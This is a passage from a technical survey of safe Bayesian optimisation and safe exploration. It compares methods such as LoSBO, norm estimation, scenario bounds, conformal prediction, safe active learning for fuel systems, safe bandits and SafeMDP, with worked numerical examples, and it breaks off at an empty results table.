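The correct norm removed all violations, but 30% of the runs did not start. A more cautious bound, twice as large, raised this to 68%. A cautious bound is also hard to choose deliberately, because an engineer may have a feeling for how fast a temperature can rise, but hardly for the RKHS norm of a function nobody has measured. The kernel matters too, because setting its length scale four times too long made Real-β-SafeOpt violate the constraint again.

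The user also cannot tune β on the real system until the violations stop, because the tuning runs would cause the damage that β is supposed to prevent.

### A limit on slope and a limit on noise

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing trials but takes the safety decision away from it. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x, LoSBO certifies every x′ that satisfies

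y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz condition with y − E in place of the model's lower bound. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe whatever the kernel or β, and a bad choice of either only wastes trials.

In the team's tests, LoSBO also optimised better than Real-β-SafeOpt, even when Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct kernel and norm. This is probably because LoSBO can explore with β = 2, while Real-β-SafeOpt has to use a large multiplier for everything. There is no proof that LoSBO explores the whole reachable safe set, and the team suspect that it would get stuck on some functions, though they found none. They also tested a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, which doesn't need the grid of decisions, in up to ten dimensions.

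Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. This is plausible for a motor or a heating system, but less so for a patient's response to stimulation.

The noise limit E deserves as much scrutiny as L. Normally distributed noise has no maximum. If its standard deviation is 0.2 and the user sets E = 0.6, the probability that a single reading is too high by more than E is only 0.13%, but the probability of at least one such error in 100 readings is about 13%. Raising E to 0.8 lowers the probability over 100 readings to 0.3%, but it also shortens the certified distance, which falls from 0.2 to 0.1 for a reading of 1 and L = 2.

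### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep the norm and try to learn it. The obvious estimate is the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the readings. This estimate can err only by being too low, because the true function may be more irregular between the measured points. Safety requires that any error make the estimate too high.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, obtain an upper estimate by simulation. In each round they generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings up to noise, and calculate the norm of each. They discard some of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as B. A formula determines how many they may discard, nearly 80 with their settings. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction serves only as a minimum for the estimate, and the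 proof does not depend on it.

In a check on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. The team also added corrections to trained policies in six simulated control tasks, with up to eight parameters to adjust, and their algorithm improved the reward in all six without violating the safety limit. SafeOpt often violated the limit when they gave it a small norm, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when they gave it a large one. The new method also ran 30 trials on a real Furuta pendulum, which is balanced on a rotating arm, and all were safe.

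The formal guarantee is weaker than this record. At the settings used in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of a fully safe run is about 89%, with 99% confidence in the simulation step. The guarantee also assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the simulated functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the process that produced the real system, and that the assumption makes the method essentially Bayesian. Instead of guessing B, the user has to trust the procedure that generates the simulated functions.

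The team's second idea is to estimate separate norms for small regions around the trials, because a function may be smooth where it is safe and vary sharply where it is unsafe. Suppose a controller multiplies a deviation by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. A single norm that covers both settings is enormous, and using it would prevent exploration even well inside the safe region.

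*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a method with more theoretical support. It fits the smoothest function through a grid of points, refines the grid several times, and records how the norm of the fit grows. For certain common kernels, theory predicts the form of this growth, so the method can extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. One version estimates the norm itself and another estimates an upper bound. On one-dimensional test functions with known norms, both came within 1% of the true value, although in one case the estimated upper bound was about 0.002% below it.

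These estimates need noise-free readings on a dense grid, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. The function must also be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it must be possible to evaluate it anywhere. These conditions suit the team's application, which replaces a slow but computable controller with a fast approximation, but the estimates do not help a learner that must know the norm before it can determine where it may measure.

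### Drawing the whole function at random

If the user is willing to specify a distribution over functions, the norm is not needed. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) constructs the bounds directly from simulated functions, called scenarios. Each scenario is a sum of basis functions with random weights, adjusted to fit the readings. The lowest and highest scenario values at every decision are the lower and upper bounds.

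If the true function is drawn from the same distribution as thousands of scenarios, it is unlikely to leave the range that they cover. The argument does not use a Lipschitz constant or a norm, and the functions may even have jumps, as long as the chosen distribution produces them.

The number of scenarios required depends on the grid. For 1,000 decisions, a failure probability of 10% and a confidence of 99.9%, the standard theory requires 21,338 scenarios. In the team's example, only 41 of them determined the bounds, since the others lay inside the range at every decision. A refined theory counts the scenarios that determined the bounds once the calculation is done. It required 674 scenarios for the final bounds and 1,877 in total, and gave tighter bounds over most of the domain.

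The safety theorem bounds the failure probability of each round separately. At the 10% setting, it allows a failure probability of up to 10% in each of the 20 rounds that the team ran on a real pendulum. No trial broke a limit, but the theorem alone would not have justified much confidence in that outcome. Limiting the risk of the whole run to 10% would require a setting of 0.5% per round and many more scenarios.

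The method fits each scenario to the data by making the smallest change to the random function's weights that makes it agree with the readings. In general, this does not produce the same distribution as Bayesian updating. Besides a correct prior, the guarantee therefore assumes that the true function, given the data, follows the distribution that this adjustment creates.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses scenario methods only to bound the noise, which can be of many different kinds. It still assumes a known RKHS norm for every constraint function.

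### Accepting a fixed share of violations

Conformal prediction methods adjust a model's intervals according to how often those intervals have been wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies the online form to safe Bayesian optimisation. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, becomes more cautious after an unsafe trial and can relax after safe ones. It keeps the fraction of unsafe trials at or below a limit α that the user chooses.

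This guarantee assumes nothing about the constraint function q. The function may have jumps or an infinite norm, and the Gaussian process may have the wrong kernel. If measurements of q are noise-free, the limit on the share of violations holds with certainty. If they are noisy, it holds with a probability the user chooses, provided there is a known bound on the probability of large measurement errors.

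However, α cannot be zero. With α = 0.05 and 100 trials, the algorithm is allowed five unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company testing candidate drugs that wants to limit how many turn out to have side effects. SAFE-BOCP suits a problem with a failure budget, as Kim and colleagues define it. It cannot enforce the strict requirement of no failures, because it corrects its intervals by observing failures, and the first failure may destroy the machine.

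| Approach | What the user must know or accept | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Kernel, norm bound B, noise level R, Lipschitz constant L | All trials safe with probability 1 − δ |
| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant L, noise limit E | All trials safe with certainty |
| Norm estimated from data (2025) | Simulated and true norms share a distribution | All trials safe with a stated probability |
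| Scenario bounds (2026) | Simulated and true functions share a distribution | Each trial safe with a stated probability |
| SAFE-BOCP | Some trials will be unsafe | Share of unsafe trials stays at or below α |

### Neural networks and recalibration

Gaussian processes are hard to use with images or very large data sets, so reinforcement learning often uses neural networks in their place. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as σ. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, which has to be approximated in practice.

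Either model can supply the μ and σ used in the safe-set rule, but for networks of practical size there is generally no counterpart to the norm formulas for setting β, the number of standard deviations that suffices at every input. An ensemble's members share an architecture and a data set, so their predictions far from the data may be wrong yet nearly identical. Multiplying a spread of almost zero by 2, or even by 20, does not make the interval wide enough to cover the error. Ensembles can still work well in control tasks, but that success is evidence only about those tasks.

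The safety proof by As and colleagues applies to Gaussian processes with a norm bound. For Bayesian neural networks, they cite a 2018 method by Kuleshov and colleagues for recalibrating the model after training. Recalibration compares the model's intervals with data not used in training and corrects the stated probabilities until, for instance, the 90% intervals contain 90% of the readings.

Recalibration is useful, but it establishes much less than the definition in *ACTSAFE* requires, partly because it checks readings, while the definition concerns the function underneath them. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's mean is wrong by 0.3 everywhere. The 90% intervals for new readings then still contain 88% of them. Recalibration would barely change these intervals, although an error of 0.3 in q could easily determine whether a decision is safe.

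More seriously, the check averages over the places where data already exist. Of 100 held-out decisions, 95 might lie well inside the safe set and 5 at its edge. If the 95% intervals contain the truth for all of the 95 and none of the 5, their coverage is 95% and they pass the check. An expansion rule then sends the next trials to the edge, where the intervals are wrong.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this feedback covariate shift, because earlier observations influence where the next data come from. If the new way of choosing actions is fixed in advance, statistical corrections can reweight the old data to resemble the new. But if the learner uses the corrected intervals to decide how to act, it favours options whose risk the data happen to understate, and the original guarantee no longer applies. This is the same problem as with the 1,000 decisions,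 except that the learner is choosing between policies instead of single decisions.

Fresh calibration data from the edge would help, but collecting them requires running trials there. A recalibrated network is therefore best suited to settings where an occasional violation is acceptable, or where a safeguard that does not rely on the network can intervene.

### What to ask of a model

To support the strict form of the safety rule, a model has to supply:

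1. A lower bound on q for every decision that the learner might try, including those far from the data.
2. A stated probability that all these bounds hold together, over all decisions and all rounds.
3. Validity when the learner chooses its own trials on the basis of earlier readings.
4. An assumption that connects tried decisions to untried ones, with any constants in it known before the first risky trial.
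5. A description of the noise, separate from the epistemic uncertainty.
6. Bounds that tighten as data arrive, since otherwise the safe set never grows.

A Gaussian process with a correct kernel, B and R meets all six requirements. LoSBO meets the first five with L and E, and usually the sixth, although only an unusually high reading can bring LoSBO's lower bound close to the true value. An ensemble with a hand-picked β fails the second requirement and usually the fourth.

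The fourth item is the hardest for a language-model agent. Instructions such as "delete the copy" and "delete the original" are almost identical as text but may have opposite consequences. One could measure the distance between numerical representations of the texts, but would then have to know how fast danger can change with that distance.

Conformal policy control compares probabilities instead of distances. It starts from a safe policy, whose average risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy trained for better performance. Both policies give a probability for any action, and the method caps the ratio of the new policy's probability to the safe policy's. If an action has a probability of 1% under the safe policy and 20% under the new one, the ratio is 20. A cap of 3 lowers the action's probability to 3%, before all probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

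The method then uses data from the safe policy to determine how high the cap may be. It weights each recorded outcome by how much more or less likely the capped policy is to produce it than the safe policy. Starting from a very low cap, the method raises it step by step as long as the weighted average loss, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, stays within the user's limit α. The safe policy takes the place of the seed set, and a region counts as near if the safe policy visits it often enough to provide data.

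Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the resulting policy exceeds α by at most a small amount, which depends on how much the cap would change if one data point were different. The proof uses exact weights, which take too much computation, so the practical version approximates them. The proof also requires the mix of tasks to stay the same over time.

The test used a small language model of 14 million parameters to propose sequences in an artificial version of molecule design. The share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without a cap, but followed the chosen limit with one. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs because fewer evaluations were wasted. An invalid sequence in this test only wasted an evaluation, so a 60% limit would be far too high for an agent that can delete files.

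The method does well on the third item of the checklist and offers a workable solution to the fourth. It does not satisfy the first two because, like a CMDP budget, it limits an average and does not bound individual actions. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) also uses conformal prediction to give language-model agents reliability guarantees. For a single irreversible action, an agent would still need something closer to q(x) ≥ 0, which requires an assumption about how the consequences of one action relate to those of another.

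## Safe experimental design, active learning and bandits

SafeOpt picks decisions from its safe set to find the best one. Active learning and bandit algorithms can keep that safe set and change only the selection rule, with active learning aiming to learn the most and bandit algorithms aiming to lose the least reward. As in Bayesian optimisation, every decision certified as safe remains available in the next round. GoOSE separates safety from selection most completely, since it lets an existing learner suggest decisions and checks only whether they are safe.

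### Measuring where the model is least certain

Schreiter et al. designed safe active learning for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines, where engineers need an accurate model but must avoid critical operating points. The method uses two Gaussian processes, one for the output f and one for the safety signal q. Each round, it solves

maximise σ_f(x) over all x with P(q(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α

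where σ_f(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction for f and α is the risk the user accepts. The method measures information by entropy, which for a Gaussian prediction rises with the standard deviation. The most informative trial is therefore the one whose result the model can predict least well.

If the prediction for q(x) is Gaussian, the probability requirement is equivalent to requiring the familiar lower bound, μ(x) − zσ(x), to be at least 0, where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of α in the lower tail. An α of 2.3% corresponds to z = 2, the multiplier in the earlier numerical example. After the single reading of 1 at x = 0, the predicted probability of being safe is 99.9% at x = 0.25, 95.5% at x = 0.5 and 77% at x = 1. A risk limit of 5% therefore allows x = 0.5 as the next trial, but a limit of 1% does not.

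The method needs no list of expanders. Uncertainty grows with distance from the data, so in this example the most uncertain certified decision lies at the edge of the safe set, where a reading also helps to certify new decisions. Later the learner returns to gaps in the interior. Those trials do little to expand the safe set, but they are necessary for a good model of f. Expansion can be slow if f varies gradually and q varies sharply, because the learner has little reason to take the extra readings near the boundary that would show whether the next decision is safe.

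### A fuel pump that cannot jump between settings

In *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues adapted the method to a gasoline engine. They believed this was its first test on a real system. A pump delivers fuel to a pressurised rail, which feeds the injectors. The learner sets the engine speed and the pump's actuation, and the rail pressure p is both the output to be modelled and the source of danger. Automatic protection usually prevents a real violation, but each attempt at an unsafe setting still stresses the engine, wastes measuring time and may end in an emergency shutdown.

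The original method requires the length scales of both models, roughly the distances over which the functions change appreciably, to be known before the first risky trial. Engineers would normally model a system like this one with about 25 measurements, and a separate batch for estimating length scales would use up many of them. The team therefore estimated the length scales during the run. This is risky for the safety model, because overestimating its length scale makes the certified range too wide. In the numerical example, a length scale four times too long would extend the certified range after the first reading from 0.42 to 1.68. To limit this risk, the team capped the safety model's length scale at a quarter of the input range until it had 10 measurements, and at half the range until it had 20. These caps are cautious guesses, justified only by a rough argument and by good results in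 practice.

The method of Schreiter et al. can learn from labels that mark a setting only as safe or unsafe. But if exploration starts deep inside the safe region, the early labels are all "safe" and give no information about how quickly safety deteriorates. Schillinger and colleagues also changed the safety signal, fitting an ordinary Gaussian process to the value 1 − p/p_max instead, where p is the pressure and p_max is the highest pressure allowed.

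The engine also cannot jump between settings, because its speed changes gradually and a sudden change in the inputs can make the pressure overshoot. A straight path between two safe settings may cross an unsafe one. The team chose one central safe setting, returned to it between measurements, and required safety at several points along the path to each new setting. This works if every straight line from the central setting to a safe setting stays inside the safe region, which was approximately true for this system.

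### Choosing a ramp instead of a point

Even a gradual change matters if the output depends on the past. The same engine speed can produce different pressures depending on whether the engine is speeding up or slowing down. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper, include recent settings in the model's input:

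xₖ = (uₖ, uₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₂, …)

Here uₖ is the vector of control settings at time k. One trial is now a short ramp that starts where the previous ramp ended and passes through m inputs x₁, …, x_m. The learner picks the end point, subject to

P(q(x₁) ≥ 0, …, q(x_m) ≥ 0) > 1 − α

If each of the five inputs in a ramp is safe with probability 98%, the whole ramp is safe with probability 90% when the errors are independent and 98% when they are perfectly correlated. The Gaussian process supplies the correlations, but the joint probability has no simple formula, so it is estimated by sampling. Sampling is slow when the required probability is close to one, so Tebbe and Zimmer's *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* replaces much of it with a provable bound.

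Among the permitted ramps, the learner picks the one whose predicted covariance matrix of f has the largest determinant. This extends the variance rule to several correlated measurements, since the determinant is large when the predictions are uncertain and not strongly correlated with each other.

To keep the total risk over N ramps below δ, Zimmer and colleagues set α = δ/N. For 250 ramps and a total risk of 5%, each ramp must be safe with probability 99.98%. The theorem adds up the risks of only the ramps that the learner runs, whereas the guarantees of the previous section needed bounds for every decision at once. This is enough because the guarantee is Bayesian. It assumes that the prior is correct, so the Gaussian process gives the correct probability of danger however the learner used earlier data to choose the ramp.

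In a simulation with two control settings and their previous values as inputs, the method learned f faster and covered the safe region sooner than a learner that picked permitted ramps at random, and its results varied less over five repetitions. The next test used a simulated fuel system with a pressure limit of 18 MPa, 25 starting ramps around a setting chosen by an expert, and 250 planned ramps of five points each. The corrected paper gives two values of α for this test, 0.5 and 0.8. Under the rule α = δ/N, with N = 250, any α above 0.004 corresponds to a total risk of more than 100%, so neither value guarantees safety for the whole run. The test can show how efficiently the method learns, but not whether it is strictly safe.

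The 2022 overview *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems* by Zimmer, Li and colleagues describes a test of the dynamic method in a real car, where the pressure never exceeded 18 MPa. The team trained models on the actively chosen data and on two conventional signals, ramps and chirps (oscillations of rising frequency), then tested every model on all three kinds of data. Models trained on the actively chosen data did at least as well as those trained on a conventional signal that differed from the test data. All the models had fairly large errors because their structure was too simple for the system. The overview recommends a strict safety threshold where a violation could cause an explosion and a looser one where it would only cause a shutdown.

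How the learner chooses its trials can affect safety in practice, although it would not if the bounds were valid. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) compares two selection rules on the rail-pressure problem. With the entropy rule, 97.5% of the measured points were safe. With a rule that considers the expected error over a wider region, 99.2% were safe and the final model was significantly more accurate. Over 1,000 measurements, that is 25 unsafe points versus 8. The entropy rule is probably less safe because it selects the most uncertain points, where a small error in the safety model does the most harm.

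Another way to save trials is to learn several outputs together. In an engine test described in the 2022 overview, the learner modelled hydrocarbon and oxygen in the exhaust while keeping the engine's temperature below a limit. The two gases are physically related, so a reading of one gives information about the other. For the same number of measurements, the combined model with safe active learning had a smaller error than either separate models with safe active learning or a combined model without active selection.

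### Bandits that learn the constraint before chasing reward

The usual measure of performance in a bandit problem is the cumulative regret

R_T = (f(x*) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x*) − f(x_T))

where x* is a benchmark decision and x₁, …, x_T are the decisions tried in T rounds. A method has no regret in the long run if R_T/T tends to zero. SafeOpt's theorem does not bound the regret.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove a regret bound for SGP-UCB. For the first T′ rounds, the algorithm tries random members of the seed set. After that, it certifies each decision by that decision's own lower bound, without a Lipschitz constant, and, like Safe-UCB, tries the certified decision with the highest upper bound on f.

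Safe-UCB can get stuck before it has certified the better decisions. SGP-UCB avoids this by making the seed phase long enough to certify x* before the search for reward begins. Its benchmark x* is the best decision with q(x) ≥ ε, so it keeps a margin ε from the safety limit. If the confidence bounds hold, the lower bound at x* is at most 2√β σ_q(x*) below the true value. It is therefore non-negative once

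σ_q(x*) ≤ ε / (2√β)

For a constraint with finitely many unknown coefficients, random seed trials achieve this after about

T′ = 8σₙ²β_T / (λε²)

rounds, where σₙ² is the noise variance. The number λ measures how well the seeds cover all the directions in which the constraint can vary. It is zero if some direction is missing. A second condition on T′, which depends on the failure probability, usually matters less. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, and for large enough T, the regret then satisfies

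R_T ≤ B·T′ + √(C T β_T γ_T)

Here B bounds the reward lost in one trial, C depends on the noise, and γ_T is the information gain for f. The second term is the regret of the same optimistic rule without a safety constraint. The safety constraint adds the regret of the seed phase, which grows only logarithmically with T when ε is fixed.

### What a linear constraint makes easier

Safe-LUCB (Amani et al., 2019) assumes that the reward and the constraint are both linear, and SGP-UCB extends it to other kernels. Suppose the constraint function is q(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ − h, with h known and θ₁ and θ₂ unknown. Readings at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give estimates of the two coefficients and hence of the whole function. If each reading has a noise standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 readings at each point determine q to within a standard deviation of 0.02 everywhere on the unit circle, including at points the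 learner has never been near, such as (−0.6, 0.8). The learner therefore need not expand outwards from the seeds. A linear constraint also cannot fall below zero and then rise above it again along a line.

The regret bound for this case grows roughly as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and the seed phase, which can still be long. Suppose there are 1,000 possible decisions and 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and the same noise. With seeds at (1, 0) and (0, 1), λ is 0.5 and the formula requires about 4,000 seed trials. With seeds half as far from the origin, λ falls to 0.125 and the requirement rises to about 16,000 trials, more than the 10,000 rounds available.

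The margin ε also adds regret that the theorem's √T rate does not include. If the best safe decision in a linear problem lies on the boundary of the safe set, staying ε away from it loses reward in proportion to ε in every round, or about εT in total. Reducing ε lengthens the seed phase in proportion to 1/ε². The two losses balance when ε shrinks as T^(−1/3), and the total regret against the true optimum then grows as T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. The average regret still vanishes, but the total grows faster than √T.

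For d linear coefficients, d independent seeds are enough. The squared-exponential kernel of the earlier examples has infinitely many coefficients, so Amani and colleagues approximate it with a finite number, of order (d + log(T/ε))^d. The seed set must contain at least that many suitable decisions. Without the unknown constant, this gives about 180 seeds for d = 2, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and about 1.2 million for d = 5. Seeds crowded into a small region may formally satisfy the condition, but they make λ tiny and the seed phase very long.

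SafeOpt can begin from one seed, but its guarantee covers only the best decision reachable from that seed. SGP-UCB is measured against the best decision anywhere that meets the margin, even one in a separate safe region. This stronger guarantee is possible because the user already knows much more about where the system is safe.

### A heat pump with a simpler safeguard

In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) use a Gaussian process for learning but not for safety. Their study, by the truck maker DAF, Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, tuned the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle. The learner chose a temperature setpoint for the refrigerant and waited for the system to settle. The reward combined efficiency with how well the system met the cooling demand, and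 the refrigerant pressure had to stay below 21 bar. The team calls the method reinforcement learning but treats the task as a contextual bandit, where the context is the outside temperature and humidity, and one setpoint does not affect the result of the next.

The Gaussian process predicts only the reward. For safety, the team uses a barrier function that grows as the measured pressure approaches its limit. The permitted step towards the limit is inversely proportional to this function, and exploration stops one bar below the limit. The method assumes that pressure rises or falls steadily with the setpoint, so the team can use two small initial steps to find which direction is dangerous.

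| Method in simulation | Experiments | Time | Distance from best setpoint | Respected the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 18 | 1.50 h | 0.3 °C | Yes |
| Most uncertain setpoint | 22 | 1.83 h | 0.5 °C | No |
| Random setpoint | 25 | 2.08 h | 0.2 °C | No |

The safe method took 28% less time than random exploration and 18% less than the uncertainty rule. Its setpoint was 1.25% from the best one, which reduced the reward by only 0.1%. It missed the best setpoint, 24 °C, because that lay just inside the one-bar margin. The time savings are harder to interpret because the other two methods had no safety rule and searched everything from 3 to 40 °C, while the safe method stopped at 23.7 °C. A fairer comparison would restrict all three methods to the same safe range.

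On a real vehicle, the method came within 2% of the best reward under pressure limits of 21 and 19 bar, and did not exceed either limit. These were not demanding tests of the safeguard, because the best setpoint was 14.4 °C in both cases and the pressure reached its limit only above 21 °C.

The method has no confidence bound for untried setpoints, but it still implicitly assumes some smoothness. The published settings allow a step of about 0.18 °C at the stopping margin. In the simulation, pressure near the limit rose by about 0.8 bar per degree, so this step would add 0.14 bar. On a system where pressure could rise by 6 bar per degree, the same step would cross the limit. Garg and colleagues chose the barrier's shape by trial and error, and that choice served the same purpose as the Lipschitz constant in LoSBO.

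### When one decision is a whole random run

A trial may also be an entire run of a moving system, provided it can return to its starting condition afterwards. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, consider systems such as a drone in turbulent wind, where the same control produces a different path each time. Each decision sets the control's parameters and the length of the run. They aim to learn the probability distribution of the system's position at every moment under every control.

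The learner models this distribution and two probabilities: that the system is in the safe region at a given time, and that the run ends where a reset is possible. It certifies a control if pessimistic bounds on both probabilities exceed their thresholds. Starting from at least one control known to be safe and resettable, it repeatedly picks the certified control and time it is most uncertain about. It stops when the uncertainty falls below a chosen level η throughout the certified set. The proof needs smooth dynamics and known limits on RKHS norms.

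The safety requirement applies to each moment separately, which makes it weaker than a requirement on the whole run. Suppose each run has ten critical moments, and a different tenth of the runs leaves the safe region at each one. At each moment, 90% of the runs are safe, yet every run is unsafe at some point. The joint condition that Zimmer and colleagues place on a whole ramp would rule this out.

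The theorem also requires the learner to run each control many times. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the learner needs N controls, where N is at most of order 1/η³, provided that it runs each one on the order of N³ times. Ignoring constants, 1,000 controls would need a billion runs each. The team simulated an object moving in a square with strong disturbances in one area, and estimated the probabilities from 200 paths.

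After 1,000 rounds, Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the predicted safety probabilities on controls from the whole range. The mean squared error was 0.002 with no safety restriction, 0.37 when each control had to be safe with probability at least 50%, and 0.70 when the threshold was 90%. Predicting 0.5 for every control would give an error of at most 0.25, so the restricted models cannot reliably judge an arbitrary new control. This is probably because their predictions fall towards zero far from the data, even for controls that are safe. Such errors are cautious, so they need not endanger the system.

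### When a function counts as learned

An optimiser can stop once no reachable decision could be much better than its recommendation, even if it has measured large regions poorly. A learner that aims to estimate f must both certify every reachable decision as safe and reduce its uncertainty about f across all of them, and doing one does not guarantee the other.

Zimmer and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the average determinant of the predicted covariance falls at least as fast as (log n)^(d+1)/n, where n is the number of ramps and d the number of inputs. Their fuel model has seven inputs, so the bound is proportional to (log n)⁸/n, which is still rising at n = 250 and drops below 1 only at about 2 × 10¹¹ ramps. The bound is therefore of little use for a test of realistic length. A small determinant also does not guarantee accurate predictions. Two predictions with a standard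 deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.999 have a determinant of only 0.002, although the correlation makes neither one more certain.

The theorem applies to the safe sets the learner obtains, but does not establish how large they become. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove a stronger accuracy result that holds at every point of the certified set, but leave the analysis of the set's size to future work. In their simulation, controls close to the safety threshold slowed expansion, much as the shallow dip did for SafeOpt.

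On a finite list of decisions, existing methods could supply both parts. As in StageOpt, a learner could first expand the safe set, using a method that provably certifies everything reachable, such as ISE, and then measure f wherever it remains uncertain within that set. This would take many trials in regions that an optimiser could ignore, and f would remain unknown beyond the reachable set. That wouldn't matter to an engineer who wants only the best safe setting, but one who wants to simulate a fault in which the fuel pressure exceeds its limit would need to know f there.

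## Decisions that change the state, with known transitions

SafeOpt can try any certified decision next, but a rover has to drive to the place it will measure. The drive may cross dangerous ground or end in a crater whose walls are too steep to climb. SafeOpt's safe set is not enough to avoid these dangers, even if the learner knows exactly where every action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe.

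### Safe states with no safe way in or out

Consider five states connected by one-way and two-way moves. At every step the learner has to follow one of the arrows:

A ⇄ B → C → D → E → A

A and B are the seed set. Only D is unsafe.

| State | Constraint function q | Safe in itself | Safe way in | Safe way back to the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Yes | Seed | Seed |
| B | 0.4 | Yes | Seed | Seed |
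| C | 0.3 | Yes | Yes, from B | No, the only exit leads to D |
| D | −0.2 | No | Yes, from C | Yes, through E |
| E | 0.5 | Yes | No, the only entrance is from D | Yes, to A |

With accurate enough bounds, SafeOpt's rule would certify both C and E. The learner can enter C safely, but its next move takes it to D. It could return home safely from E, but it can reach E only through D. Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, compare regions like E to islands and regions like C to basins. In this example, a careful learner has to stay in A and B permanently.

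### Where the return condition comes from

The requirement that an agent be able to return comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Most exploration algorithms at the time assumed ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its starting point.

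Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if the learner could stop following it at a random time and still return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. This probability accounts for both randomness in the transitions and the learner's uncertainty about them.

They also show that a list of safe states cannot express this requirement when transitions are random. Suppose that each time a car crosses an icy patch, it has a 10% chance of sliding into a ditch it can't leave. One crossing leaves a 90% chance of getting home, but ten crossings leave only 35%. The risk depends on how often the policy crosses the patch, so the patch itself can't be labelled safe or unsafe. An uncertain map causes a different problem, because the learner can be certain that a way back exists without knowing which way it goes. For example, it might go left on one of two equally likely maps and up on the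 other.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They replace the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and subtract a penalty for the uncertainty. After every step, their algorithm solves one planning problem to find the best return policy and a second to find the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. The algorithm could handle grids of up to 50 × 100 squares.

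If every action has a single known outcome, a state either has a safe return route or does not, regardless of how many times it is visited. A set of permitted states is therefore sufficient.

### SafeMDP

Turchetta and colleagues used this simplification in SafeMDP, their algorithm of 2016. SafeMDP keeps two sets. The first, Sₜ, is SafeOpt's safe set with states in place of decisions, except that each certificate must come from a state in the previous round's version of the second set. The second set, Ŝₜ, contains the states that the learner may actually choose as destinations:

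Ŝₜ = Sₜ ∩ Reach(Ŝₜ₋₁) ∩ Return(Sₜ, Ŝₜ₋₁)

Reach(X) contains X and every state reachable from X in one action. Return(S, X) is built from X by repeatedly adding every state in S that has an action leading into the set so far, until no more states can be added.

Suppose the bounds certify A, B, C and E in the example, and Ŝₜ₋₁ contains A and B. The reach condition then allows A, B and C. The return condition allows A, B and E, since E leads to A while C leads only to D. Only A and B meet both conditions.

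If there is also an action from C to E, C meets the return condition through E, so the learner may enter C. In the next round, E is one action away and becomes a permitted destination too. The planned return route from C runs through E, which the learner has never visited, but this is acceptable because the model has already certified E.

SafeMDP looks for expanders within Ŝₜ and picks the one with the widest interval, as SafeOpt does. It then takes the shortest safe path there and measures q on arrival, so a single measurement may require many moves.

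Safety can also depend on the action. For example, a rover may be able to descend a slope that it cannot climb. SafeMDP handles this by inserting an artificial state for each action and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. "Climbing from s to s′" becomes a state with its own value of q and a single exit, to s′.

SafeMDP's theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's and similar assumptions, except that safe paths must also connect all the seed states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never visits an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified every state that a learner with accuracy ε could safely reach and return from. SafeOpt's safety guarantee carries over in full, but SafeMDP has no reward to maximise, and its bound covers only the number of measurements, not the moves between them.

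The team tested the algorithm on elevation data from Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. A step was unsafe if it climbed more steeply than 25°, which is about 0.47 metres per step, while descents were always allowed. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each variant ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe action.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
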